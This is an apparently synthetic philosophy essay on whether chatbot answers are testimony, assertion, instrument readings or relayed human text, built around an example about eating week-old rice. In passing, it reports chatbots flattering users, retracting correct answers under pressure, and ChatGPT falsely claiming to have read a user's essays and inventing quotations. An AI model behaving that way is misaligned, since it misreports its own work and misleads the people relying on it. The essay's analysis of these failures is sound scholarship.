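# Is a language model a testifier or a conduit of human testimony?

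## What is testimony, and what else could a language model's answer be?

In philosophy, testimony means telling someone that something is so, in speech or writing, in a way that can give the hearer a reason to believe it. It includes much more than what witnesses say in court. People know their own birthdays by testimony, and nearly all of their history, medicine and geography. David Hume held that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony (quoted in Gelfert 2018, *Testimony*). Most philosophers agree that people gain knowledge this way, but they disagree about how. They developed their theories with human speakers in mind. People now ask chatbots, which use large language models to answer in ordinary sentences, many questions they once asked a friend or a librarian, and it is not obvious that the theories apply to these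 answers.

Suppose Karl finds cooked rice that has been in his refrigerator for a week, and he asks a chatbot whether he can still eat it. The answer he gets is that the rice is no longer safe. What kind of thing is this answer?

The answer might be a speaker's word, which would make the model a testifier. Karl may then believe it much as he would believe a friend, and the same things would undermine it, such as signs that the speaker is dishonest or knows nothing about the subject. The forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) rejects this description outright. It argues that people who exchange words care chiefly about the mind that produced them, and that a model's text has no such mind behind it.

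A language model's answer might instead be a reading, like the position of the needle on a fuel gauge. Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, takes from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg the notion of an instrument-based belief, which a person forms by relying on a device's output. On this view, the model's honesty is irrelevant. Karl can reasonably believe its answer if answers of this sort are right often enough, and he should doubt it if he learns that the model has a record of wrong answers about food or that the latest version has a fault. An answer could be a reading even if its sentences had no literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's sentences have none, because the right intentions are missing, but that people can still gain knowledge from them.

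The remaining possibility is that the model relays what people have written. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, points out that a chatbot's response at least shows what a lot of people say on a topic. On this view the model is a conduit, and Karl first learns that people who write about leftovers mostly warn against week-old rice. To conclude anything about his own box, he has to trust those writers. They may be mistaken, the model may have garbled what they wrote, or nobody may ever have written anything of the kind. A conduit also adds no evidence of its own, so if Karl had already read the pages the answer came from, the answer should not make him any surer. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) describes a role close to this one, attributing to language models "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

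### Definitions of testimony

Karl's neighbour Ines cooks in a hospital kitchen. He shows her the box, and she tells him that the rice is unsafe. Everyone would call that testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* compares definitions of testimony that all include this case but differ on which variations of it they include.

C. A. J. Coady's 1992 definition is the most demanding. Ines testifies only if her statement is evidence that the rice is unsafe and she offers it as evidence. She must also have the competence, authority or credentials to state such a thing truly, and her statement must bear on an unsettled question and be addressed to someone who needs evidence about it. If Ines were an accountant who knew nothing about food but liked to sound as though she did, she would not be testifying by Coady's definition. That seems wrong, because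 someone who bluffs still gives testimony, even if it is bad testimony.

Peter Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, restates the weaker definition he gave in reply to Coady in 1997. To testify, Ines must offer her statement as evidence, intend Karl to believe that she has the relevant competence, and believe that the statement bears on an open question. The bluffing accountant therefore counts as testifying, and so does Ines if she speaks after Karl has settled the matter for himself but she thinks he is still wondering. Elizabeth Fricker requires even less, with no restriction on the subject matter or on how well placed the speaker is to know about it.

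Jennifer Lackey distinguishes two kinds of testimony. In speaker testimony, Ines performs an act of communication and reasonably intends it to convey, at least partly through its content, that the rice is unsafe. In hearer testimony, Karl need only reasonably take her act of communication to convey this. Suppose Ines scribbles a reminder on her own calendar, "week-old rice not safe", and Karl happens to read it. She didn't mean to inform anyone, so the reminder fails both Graham's conditions and Coady's. But Karl has learned something from her words, and Lackey's account counts them as hearer testimony.

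Coady's competence condition concerns how well placed the speaker is, and a machine with a good record might meet it, though it would still have to offer its statement as evidence. Graham replaced that condition with one about what the speaker intends, so his definition admits incompetent people but excludes a competent device that has no intentions. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) observes that most definitions require an intention to communicate, with Lackey's as the exception. He presumes that present AI systems have no mental states, though he grants that some philosophers are more optimistic. Even on Lackey's account, a chatbot's output does not automatically count as testimony. Karl's reasonable reading settles what an act of communication conveys, but someone or something must still have performed that act.

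Graham has another way of handling such cases. He separates testimony as an act from testimony as a source of belief. In his example, a castaway sets out burning driftwood to read "S.O.S.", and a passing pilot comes to believe that someone on the island needs help. Suppose instead that lightning strikes some driftwood and the burning wood happens to form the same letters. The pilot reasons the same way and forms the same belief, though there is no speaker. Graham calls the belief "comprehension-based" in both cases and argues that the pilot is equally justified in both.

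If Graham is right, Karl could be justified in believing the chatbot whether or not anything testified to him. But Graham confines the argument to justification and leaves the harder question of knowledge for later. Part of his case also depends on normal conditions, in which nearly every belief of this sort comes from a speaker and most such beliefs are true. Someone who reads machine-written answers all day is not in those conditions, so applying the argument to them requires new evidence about how often the answers are right.

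### Reductionism and non-reductionism

If Ines, the cook, has testified, what makes it reasonable for Karl to believe her? Reductionists say he needs positive reasons to think her testimony is reliable, and those reasons can't ultimately rest on testimony. He must also be able to answer any good sign that she is wrong, which philosophers call a defeater. Philosophers usually trace this view to Hume, who thought reports deserve belief because people have found from experience that they tend to be true.

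Global reductionism requires reasons to think that people's reports are reliable in general. It is hard to get these reasons without circularity, because checking Alice's word often means asking Bill, whose word also needs checking, and nobody has time to confirm more than a sliver of history or medicine in person. Elizabeth Fricker also objected that "testimony in general" is too mixed a category to have one level of reliability. A friend, for example, may be an excellent source on her own taste in music and a poor one on politics. Local reductionism requires only reasons to trust this speaker, on this topic, on this occasion. That avoids the circularity, but critics find it too strict. A three-year-old has no independent grounds for thinking her parents reliable, and a traveller who asks a stranger the way to his hotel has hardly any for trusting the stranger, yet both seem entitled to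 believe what they hear.

Non-reductionists, who draw on Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer has a right to believe what people say unless something counts against it. Reid thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them, with some sense of when not to believe. On this view, testimony is a basic source of justification, like perception. Critics often object that the view licenses gullibility. Lackey imagines aliens who drop a notebook containing a report, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. A reader who finds it has no reason to believe the report and no particular reason to doubt it. Believing it would be irrational, so a lack of reasons for doubt cannot be enough to justify belief.

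A newcomer to chatbots is in a similar position to that reader. He sees fluent English but knows nothing about the habits of whatever produced it. Reid's reason for trust does not apply to models, because it rests on a natural truthfulness in human speakers. Any tendency a model has to give true answers comes from its training, and someone has to test how strong it is. A person can therefore consistently be a non-reductionist about neighbours and a reductionist about models.

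How much the definition of testimony matters then depends on whether one is a reductionist or a non-reductionist. Cummins (2026) argues in *Can Machines Testify?* that both need a definition, because if a model's outputs are not testimony, its users can't draw on the tools for justifying belief in testimony. This is correct for non-reductionists, whose default right to believe covers only testimony, but it seems too strong for reductionists. They rely on track records and inference, which they would apply to a thermometer as readily as to a cook.

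Chatbots pose a practical difficulty for the local reductionist, because she wants reasons that bear on this source and this topic, and a single chatbot answers on every topic. Its good record on recipes is poor evidence that it is reliable on tax law. In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus (2025) surveys the strategies people use to judge more familiar sources and concludes that chatbots present a novel challenge.

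### Informants and indicators

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked what people need the concept of knowledge for. They need true beliefs about their surroundings in order to act, but their own senses reach only so far, so they need a way to pick out others who will tell them the truth. *Epistemic Analysis and the Possibility of Good Informants* (MacBain 2004) describes Craig's good informant as someone who believes the right answer to a question and has some property, detectable by the inquirer, that correlates with being right about such questions. Ines's job in the hospital kitchen might be such a property.

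Craig contrasts informants with mere sources of information, which we can call indicators. An informant tells Karl that the rice is bad, whereas an indicator lets him work it out. A person can also be an indicator. If Ines opens the box and recoils at the smell, Karl can infer from her face that the rice is bad, though she has told him nothing. In a purer case from Graham, a woman says in German that she speaks German, and a listener who understands no German gathers from her accent that she does. The listener believes exactly what she asserted but has not taken her word for it. Craig thinks an informant also cooperates with the inquirer. She can see what he is after, and they share the aim of getting him a true belief. Craig ties the concept of knowledge to informants, so a subject who lacks the belief can be at most a potential source of information.

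Chatbots are hard to place on either side of this distinction. If Karl adds that he is cooking for a small child, the chatbot adjusts its answer, much as an informant who understood his purpose would. Whether the model believes anything is disputed. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) looks instead at how people behave. People check a thermometer's calibration, but they don't argue with it or ask whether it is sincere. With an informant, they challenge claims, accept retractions and get annoyed at evasions. The paper's pragmatic argument is that people treat AI systems as informants and so take on certain commitments.

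This seems to be weak evidence about what a model is, since people also swear at printers. But challenging a chatbot, unlike challenging a thermometer, can change its next answer. It is less clear whether the change is worth anything. Bell mentions language models' sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user, as bearing on whether people are justified in relying on them. If Karl could have got the same retraction by objecting to a correct answer, the retraction gives him little reason to change his mind.

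Freiman concludes that neither established category, instrument or testimony, fits chatbots. Accounts of instruments cover the instrument and how people read it, but neglect the proposition that a chatbot's sentence expresses, while accounts of testimony assume a human testifier. He proposes a new category, "technology-based beliefs". Bell doubts that changing the vocabulary does much to settle when people should rely on these systems. He recommends reasoning about them as if they were human testifiers, as scientists reason from a model to what it represents. He has a point about the vocabulary, but how well such an analogy works depends on knowing where it fails, which requires knowing roughly how the answers are produced.

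### How a model comes to answer

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it calculates a probability for every word or fragment of a word that could come next. To produce an answer, the system picks one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again.

The numbers first get their values in pretraining, when developers run the model over an enormous body of mostly human text and, at each step, adjust the numbers to make the fragment that actually came next a little more probable. If thousands of pages warn against old rice, warnings become the likely continuation of a question like Karl's. Pretraining favors true statements only indirectly, because people often write what is true and because regularities in the world help predict what they write. It also keeps no record of who wrote what. *Grounding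 Without Corrective Control* therefore predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive training more consistently than the identity of the sources.

After pretraining, a model only continues text, so it might follow Karl's question with three more questions, as if from a cooking forum. Developers then fine-tune it to answer questions. They train it first on example dialogues and then on ratings, in which people compare alternative answers and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. Raters can prefer an answer for its tone or confidence, so this second stage does not select for truth alone.

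Training on example dialogues can also teach a model to say things that the wider public never wrote. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced the stock reply in which chatbots deny being conscious, and found it almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small, carefully chosen set of example dialogues. If a chatbot is a conduit, then on some subjects it is a conduit for the few people who decided how it should talk.

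Developers can do without raters for mathematics, programming and other tasks with checkable results. In this form of reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem and an automatic test marks each one, for instance by running the code. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever led to the successful attempts. A successful solution may be one that no person has written or approved. The method is poorly suited to Karl's rice example, because no program can check the answer by itself.

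Many chatbots draw on more than their training. The system may search the web and give the model the pages it finds along with the question, or it may run a calculation and give the model the result. Two chatbots could therefore show Karl the same sentence about his rice, one drawing on patterns learned in pretraining and the other on a food agency's current advice, which it had just retrieved. Unless the system displays its searches, he cannot tell from the wording whether the answer came from training or from a search.

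## Can a language model assert anything?

Even Lackey's broad definition of testimony requires an act of communication. When Ines tells Karl that his rice is unsafe, that act is an assertion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines asserting as claiming that something is the case. This takes more than producing the right sentence. If Ines says "week-old rice is unsafe" to test a microphone, she has claimed nothing about rice. Philosophers disagree about whether Karl's chatbot claims anything when it produces the same sentence.

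In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) collect reasons to think that a language model might be able to assert things. People use chatbots because the answers are often informative, so the purpose of the answers is arguably to inform. Chatbots also seem to tell stories at some times and state facts at others. Users don't complain that a short story they asked for is false, but they do complain when a chatbot invents a court case, which suggests that they took it to be presenting the case as fact. When someone challenges a chatbot's statement, the chatbot usually defends or withdraws it, much as a person would.

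### Belief, intention and the airport loudspeaker

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, who wrote in 1973 that the concept of assertion depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Ines could believe that the rice is fine and still choose to tell Karl that it isn't. Williams thought that a machine has no such choice, and that if the link between its inner state and its output fails, it has broken down. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024) use this point in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios* to distinguish people from machines, which can malfunction but cannot be insincere.

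Many philosophers also hold that assertion requires an intention to produce speech, which is why the lightning in Graham's driftwood example asserts nothing. Paul Grice's account requires much more. When Ines warns Karl, she intends him to believe her, to recognize that intention, and to believe her partly because he recognizes it.

Williams's objection fits a machine that simply displays its inner state, which a language model does not quite do. Williams and Bayne describe work by Marks and Tegmark, who found patterns in the internal activity of two models that tracked whether an input statement was true. Shifting the activity along these patterns made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. But a model will also write a false statement if a user asks for one. This is not lying, and the inner state may not be a belief, but the output can differ from the inner state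 while the model is working normally. Williams thought this was possible only for a being that decides what to say.

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller answer the objection by asking what belief and intention contribute to assertion. Suppose an airport employee announces over a loudspeaker that a flight now leaves from gate 12, and then a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. The employee has made an assertion. Freiman and Miller ask why the computer hasn't, since its announcement has the same function, sounds the same, and the same explanation accounts for how passengers get knowledge from it. Almotahari (2025) quotes the passage in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*.

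Freiman and Miller call what the computer does "quasi-testimony" or "quasi-assertion". A machine's output qualifies if its makers designed it to produce output that people experience much like testimony, and if the output also conforms to a norm close to the one that would govern a person's testimony in the same setting. An airport, for example, expects gate announcements to be correct whether a person or a machine makes them. The definition is broad enough to include the date stamp on a photograph. Williams and Bayne point out that Freiman and Miller seem to regard quasi-assertion as a kind of assertion, performed differently from the human kind.

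A defender of quasi-assertion can therefore accept everything Williams says about the concept. In Almotahari's version of the defence, the speaker's belief and intention may not help explain how the passengers come to know the gate. Perhaps all that matters is that a reliable process leads from a state carrying the information to the sentence they hear.

Elizabeth Fricker calls a nearly identical case "fake testimony". Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, quotes her on automated announcements at railway stations, which sound like a person making statements but are not. Fricker nonetheless accepts that a traveller who discovers this keeps her grounds for believing what she heard. Fricker therefore agrees with Freiman and Miller about what the traveller can learn, but not about what to call it.

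The loudspeaker is a favourable case for machines, though. Its system announces a few kinds of fact from records that the airport's staff keep up to date, and regular travellers know how often it is wrong. Karl has no comparable experience of his chatbot's answers about rice. The comparison shows at most that the lack of a human speaker does not prevent knowledge when the other conditions for knowledge are met.

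### Functions and sanctions

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, replace belief and intention with two other requirements for assertion. The entity's outputs must have a descriptive function, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it.

An output has a descriptive function if its job is to be true or informative, as a heart's job is to pump blood. Butlin and Viebahn hold that the outputs of a model straight out of pretraining lack this function, because their only job is to be probable. If most people who write about rice repeat a myth, a pretrained model that repeats the myth has done what its training shaped it to do. Developers can change the outputs' job by fine-tuning the model for correctness, or for "groundedness", which means keeping to what its sources support. Butlin and Viebahn allow that such a model may produce outputs with a descriptive function.

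Butlin and Viebahn argue that even the fine-tuned model cannot be a target of sanctions. Assertion is a social practice with norms, and on their account a speaker belongs to the practice only if it can be sanctioned for breaking them. Williams and Bayne set out three conditions for this: people must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to their judgements, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Karl can keep track of how often a chatbot is wrong, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn see little reason to think that anything is bad for a chatbot.

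They support the demand for interests with an imaginary thermometer. It has a button that people press when a reading is wrong, and after enough presses it cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its accuracy and it responds, but nobody would conclude that it asserts the temperature or that pressing the button punishes it. For a system to have interests, Butlin and Viebahn suggest, it would probably have to be conscious or to care about some properties of itself or its surroundings. (Sparrow and Flenady's objection from responsibility is a separate one.)

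The journal Ergo accepted the article in April 2024, and models have changed since. The case for a descriptive function is stronger now that developers also train models on automatically checked results and let them look things up. Whether models have come any closer to having interests depends on what "care" means. Suppose a model works for Karl as an agent, ordering his groceries and asking him to approve each purchase. If he stops believing what it tells him about prices, he will stop approving purchases, and it will fail at its task. In a thin sense, then, losing credibility is bad for the agent, whereas nothing similar is true of the thermometer. But if caring requires that success or failure matter to the system itself, the example doesn't show that the model cares, because a system can pursue a goal without minding whether it gets there. The verdict therefore seems right if caring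 requires this, and doubtful if the thin sense is enough.

The requirement also has awkward results for people. A toddler who answers "What did you do today?" with "zoo!" is not protecting a reputation, and Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for her in any robust sense. They conclude that assertion comes in degrees. They call the toddler a "proto-asserter", who has only some of the abilities that assertion involves, or has them only partly. Proto-assertion is related to full assertion roughly as toddling is to walking. They place chatbots in the same category, though with a different mix of abilities. The thermometer does not qualify, because it cannot explain or defend a reading. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that nothing can be a speech act to some degree, any more than a person can partly make a bet. Williams and Bayne have the more natural description of children,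 but Karl cannot tell from the label alone how much weight to give a proto-assertion about rice.

One of the abilities in question is a grasp of the norms of assertion, which experiments can test. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." Both halves could be true, but it is absurd to assert them together. Philosophers call this Moore's paradox. Like people, nearly all the models ranked these sentences below ordinary sentences and above contradictions. They were also much more willing to accept one when the speaker was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding the second as a comment. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they did not.

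So far the models seem to understand what assertion demands, but a further test suggests that their grasp is partial. Zheng and colleagues also asked each model what Robin could say in various states of belief and evidence, and separately what state she must be in if she had said a given sentence. Most models had Robin assert only what she believed. But when they interpreted her, they often ignored that rule and attributed the absurd sentence to states in which they had ruled it out. Their written reasoning suggested that they were recalling the paradox, and some mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 percent of cases. Eleven of the twelve models were open-weight and the other was Claude Haiku 5.5, so larger models may do better.

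### Almotahari's argument from respect

Mahrad Almotahari thinks that speakers pass on knowledge partly through a moral attitude, and that models lack it. His argument has six steps:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect for the other person.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So present-day language models cannot speak cooperatively.
4. Anything that makes assertions must be able to pass on knowledge in the way that the most successful assertions do.
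5. Nothing can pass on knowledge in that way unless it can speak cooperatively.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

Almotahari takes the notion of respect from the philosopher Stephen Darwall. To respect something, on Darwall's account, is to be disposed to give it proper weight in deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. This is different from admiration, and in this sense a boxer can respect an opponent's left hook. A speaker has discursive respect if she gives proper weight to what the other person wants from the conversation. Karl wants to know whether he can eat the rice, so Ines tries to say something relevant and true about that.

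To show that models lack this attitude, Almotahari looks at what people owe them. He argues that anyone who receives respect in a joint activity that depends on cooperation ought to return it, and is free riding if he doesn't. Karl would owe Ines an apology or an explanation if he walked away while she was mid-sentence, but he owes a chatbot nothing if he closes the browser tab while it is still answering. If the chatbot had shown him discursive respect, he would have owed it some in return, so it can't have shown him any. Almotahari suggests that models lack the necessary vulnerability, because a slight can make a person "feel small" and nothing comparable can happen to a model.

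This defence of step 2 looks like the weakest part of the argument. Karl can close the tab without guilt, which shows that he owes the chatbot no respect. That may be because the chatbot has no disposition to weigh his goal, or because it has the disposition but nobody can wrong it. Darwall's definition mentions only the disposition. Almotahari replies in advance that an attitude others need not return lacks the theoretical importance of respect, and so could not even count as "quasi-respect". But he introduced respect to explain how knowledge passes, and whether the speaker can be wronged seems irrelevant to that. Ines's advice about rice would be just as good if no rudeness could hurt her.

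He also argues for step 2 more directly, saying that training teaches models to produce plausible continuations without regard to fact. That is a fair description of pretraining but a poor one of fine-tuning for correctness, as Butlin and Viebahn's distinction shows.

Steps 4 and 5 depend on a technical use of "assertion". Almotahari reserves the word for a kind of speech whose nature is clearest in its best examples, where speaker and hearer cooperate in an inquiry and the hearer gains knowledge. Small children do not assert in this sense, though they do in the everyday sense. In his reply to Freiman and Miller, Almotahari says that the computer does not pass on knowledge in the way a person does, provided that the person's announcement "isn't a robotic performance of a mindless task". Many airport announcements probably are such performances, so many airport employees may not assert in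 this sense either.

Almotahari's dilemma for quasi-assertion does not need the everyday sense. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation to pass on knowledge, models cannot quasi-assert, because they cannot cooperate. If it does not, it passes on knowledge in a fundamentally different way from humans, and the loudspeaker comparison fails. A defender of quasi-assertion could accept the second alternative without giving up much. Almotahari says that models might give people knowledge as a reliable clock does, or as some animals do with their signals. He also grants that much human speech may inform people without cooperation, when the hearer has separate evidence that the speaker is reliable.

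### Chatbot talk as make-believe

Perhaps a chatbot asserts something only within a fiction. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, starts from theories that imply a chatbot's text is meaningless. Some of these theories require communicative intentions. Others require speakers to follow conventions, which they can do only if they could have done otherwise. Still others require the right causal chain between a word and the thing it names, which also raises the problem of how a model could refer to something that no person has yet named. Yet people read the text as meaningful and learn from it. Mallory proposes that they are playing a game of make-believe with words that are literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful". The text is a prop, like a doll that a child treats as a baby, and within the game a fictional character has spoken.

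Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, was shocked when his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone, and took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory thinks she was no more deluded than someone who cries at the theatre. If she had really believed the program was a person, she might have worried about switching off the computer at night.

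A game can also teach people about the world. If someone says that Crotone is in the arch of the Italian boot, a listener learns where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. On Mallory's account, calculator users similarly pretend that the machine has answered a question, and they learn the sum because the marks on the screen reliably match the correct answer.

Ruyant (2025), in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar view. He argues that a language model represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers constructed, and that people mostly use it to generate fictitious members of that class. He adds that these fictions can become performative when people take them up. For instance, a resignation letter written by a chatbot doesn't count as a resignation until somebody signs and sends it.

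Factual answers are harder for fictionalists, because people act on them and accepting them doesn't make them true. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) recalls how the journalist Ezra Klein asked GPT-5 for a children's camp on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen, all of them real, and he enrolled his children in one. When Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT in 2025 to help her choose among her essays, it claimed to have read "every word" and quoted lines that she had never written. A character's claim to have read the essays could be true in a story, as it is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Holmes lives in Baker Street, but Guinzburg complained that ChatGPT's claim was false.

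Mallory can reply that Klein and Guinzburg, like the listener who imagines the boot, were playing a game to get information, so the facts mattered all along. This is reasonable, but it means that only the system's reliability, not the pretence, distinguishes Klein's good list from Guinzburg's invented quotations, and Mallory leaves reliability to the study of particular systems. Williams and Bayne also object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot's ability to speak and a calculator's.

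Stone and Stojnić offer an account that doesn't need the fiction. They argue, against Hattiangadi and Schoubye, that a chatbot's sentence gets its ordinary English meaning from the social conventions of the language, and that meaning is "a low bar" which requires no mind in the machine. If they are right, the sentence about Karl's rice is literally true or false even if nobody has asserted it.

### The case for belief and intention

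Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever think the sceptics have built human peculiarities into their theories. *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) considers a sceptic who compares talk about AI with saying that a calculator "tells" us a sum, which no theory of speech has to take literally. Cappelen and Dever answer that a description of a calculator's circuits explains everything people want to know about it. An advanced AI system, they argue, behaves in complicated ways that its small-scale workings do not explain, and attributing contents to it helps to explain them, as it does with people. They admit that this argument is not conclusive. They also predict that theorists will find a less human-centred notion of assertion that fits such systems. Williams and Bayne reply that Cappelen and Dever neither supply this notion nor show that it would be better than the existing ones.

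Their later *Going Whole Hog* (2025) makes the bolder claim that sophisticated language models have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. The argument starts from what models plainly do, such as answering questions. Whatever answers questions correctly knows things, whatever knows things has beliefs, and whatever acts has intentions. These inferences are plausible, so a critic has to deny the starting point, and a fictionalist will say that the model answered only within the game. The fact that chatbots seem to answer questions therefore can't settle the matter, because both sides can explain it.

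Evidence from inside the models gives Cappelen and Dever some independent support. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether models satisfy various philosophical theories of representation. They argue that common objections to attributing mental states to models fail, though they see room for debate about the kind of beliefs and desires that go into complex plans. On intention, Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Todd and colleagues, who found internal states that represent a task, such as translating into Spanish, and could start or stop the task by manipulating those states. But a state that guides translation falls short of an intention that Karl should believe something because he recognizes that intention.

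Another question is who would have these beliefs. Jonathan Birch argues that several models may help produce the character in a single conversation, so no lasting mind corresponds to it. If he is right, a model could have beliefs while the character that answers Karl as "I" has none. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against the view that such characters are mere projections by the user.

### The word and the knowledge

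A large part of this dispute is about the word "assertion". Almotahari openly reserves it for one way of passing on knowledge. Fricker disagrees with Freiman and Miller about what to call announcements, though they all think people may equally well believe them. Even Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion doesn't change Karl's evidence. If the function of a chatbot's answers is to be correct, and they usually are, he has a reason to throw out the rice whether or not anyone can sanction the chatbot.

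But Almotahari's emphasis on cooperation points to a difference in how knowledge passes. Ines wants Karl to get the right answer, so if she had not known about rice, she would probably have told him so. That concern extends to subjects on which nobody has checked her. If Karl learned that she did not care whether he fell ill, he would have less reason to believe her, unless he had other evidence of her reliability. With the chatbot, he relies on whatever dispositions its training produced. Training might have given the chatbot a general tendency to admit ignorance, which would protect him much as Ines's concern does. Or it might have produced a tendency to give whatever answer would please him, as ChatGPT did when it praised essays it had not retrieved. Researchers can find out which by asking models about things the models could not know and counting the invented answers.

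## Who answers for a chatbot's false statement?

Suppose Ines had told Karl that the rice was fine, and it had made him sick. He could complain to her, and she would owe him an explanation. According to the assurance view of testimony, Karl had a reason to believe her partly because she had made herself answerable in this way.

Richard Moran set out the view in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), and Edward Hinchman defended a version of it in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005). If Ines recoils at the smell of the rice, her expression is evidence whether or not she intends it to be. But when she tells Karl something, Moran argues, she offers her statement as a reason to believe it and takes responsibility for its truth. Hinchman calls this an invitation to trust. If Karl sends the rice to a laboratory anyway, he declines the invitation and Ines may feel slighted, as a thermometer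 could not if he checked its reading. Her assurance also means that if Karl's flatmate asks how he knows about the rice, he can answer that Ines told him and leave her to defend the claim.

Jennifer Lackey objects that this explains the wrong thing. If the flatmate overhears Ines through the door, he learns as much about the rice as Karl does, even though she has assured him of nothing and he could hardly complain to her if she was wrong. The assurance seems to determine what Ines owes Karl, not how likely she is to be right. Moran's defenders can reply that people speak more carefully when they will have to answer for what they say. They often do, but then Ines's responsibility matters as a sign that she is reliable, and the flatmate can rely on that sign too.

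### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that a machine can give no assurance. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something means taking on commitments. Someone who says that a coin is pure copper is committed to its conducting electricity, to its not being aluminium, to giving reasons if challenged, and to acting accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to grab a favourite toy and run. The child does not understand the words. Brandom adds that commitments exist only among people who hold one another to them.

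The argument runs as follows:

1. To assert something is to undertake a commitment for which others can hold the speaker responsible.
2. Nobody can hold a machine responsible for its outputs.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and they cannot testify.
4. So a machine's output does not, by itself, give anyone a reason to believe or do anything.
5. So the output can justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

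Step 2 is close to a consensus among people who write about the ethics of AI. Sparrow and Flenady defend it by arguing that holding someone responsible makes sense only if that person could feel remorse, and that people can distinguish remorse from mere irritation only in beings with expressive faces and bodies. A reader who rejects these grounds can still accept the argument if she agrees that machines are not full moral agents. Butlin and Viebahn similarly require that people be able to sanction a speaker, but whether a system meets this requirement depends on whether anything can be bad for it.

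Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the testimony gap because somebody has nearly always vouched for a machine before anyone relies on it. The person who vouches remains responsible. If a doctor defends a wrong diagnosis with "the machine said so", she has offered an excuse rather than a justification. But it may be unfair to hold her responsible if she could not check the output. A community can decide who may vouch for which machines, and later change its mind, but Sparrow and Flenady think such decisions hide the gap without closing it.

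One of their supporting points is dated. They grant that ChatGPT can report that red things are not green, but say that it cannot stop when a light turns red. AI systems now drive cars, but still nobody can blame the system itself if it fails to stop.

The larger difficulty is the move from step 3 to steps 4 and 5. Suppose Karl finds an old thermometer in his cellar, with no maker's name on it. He tests it in melting ice and boiling water, compares it with his neighbour's for a month, and finds that it is never more than half a degree out. When it reads 9°C in his refrigerator, he has reason to believe the refrigerator is too warm. The thermometer has asserted nothing, and no manufacturer, shop or regulator answers for its readings.

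Sparrow and Flenady could reply that Karl has vouched for the thermometer himself. They allow that someone who sees that a machine's outputs track something may form beliefs from them, and that this person is then responsible. But in this sense Karl is responsible for every belief he forms from evidence, including his belief that there is a fire when he sees smoke, so step 5 would not distinguish machines from smoke. If accepting responsibility takes more than this, the thermometer is a counterexample. Vouching also doesn't seem to supply Karl's reason, since a sensible person would vouch for the thermometer because of its month of correct readings, and those readings had already given Karl his reason.

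Brandom imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. He accepts that a listener can infer that something red is nearby, because the squawk and the colour are reliably correlated, but he denies that the listener can use what the parrot says as a premise, because the parrot has not made a claim. Sparrow and Flenady liken AI outputs to these squawks. But if Karl had good evidence that a chatbot's sentences about food safety are nearly always true, he could infer that a new sentence about rice is true, and he would then have the same premise that Ines would have given him.

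This leaves a weaker version of the testimony gap. A machine's output can give people reasons to believe things, but the machine has no obligation to them when that output is wrong.

### Text without an author

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's forum essay *LLM-generated text is not testimony* is largely about what readers lose when nobody answers for a text. Readers want a writer to stake some reputation on each claim, so they can track how reliable she is on different subjects. They also want to ask her follow-up questions and trace a claim back to whoever first made it. Suppose David thinks people should shun Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat. If Carol and Bob both heard this from Eve, David is relying on one accuser, though he thought there were two. Benson-Tilsen argues that text from a model hides such chains because it consists of "unsourced quasi-consensus glosses".

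He concludes that people should not share a model's text as if someone had written it. If the text contains surprising claims, a person who has not investigated them does not know enough to post them, and a person who has could write something better herself.

This complaint is mainly about the person who posts the text. It would still apply if models turned out to have minds because, Benson-Tilsen says, the text would still not be the poster's testimony. One commenter pointed out that nearly the same complaint applies to someone who hires a human ghostwriter, though the practice caused little trouble while ghostwriters were expensive. Another objected that readers can't question the author of an anonymous post either. Benson-Tilsen answered that they can try, and the author may reply.

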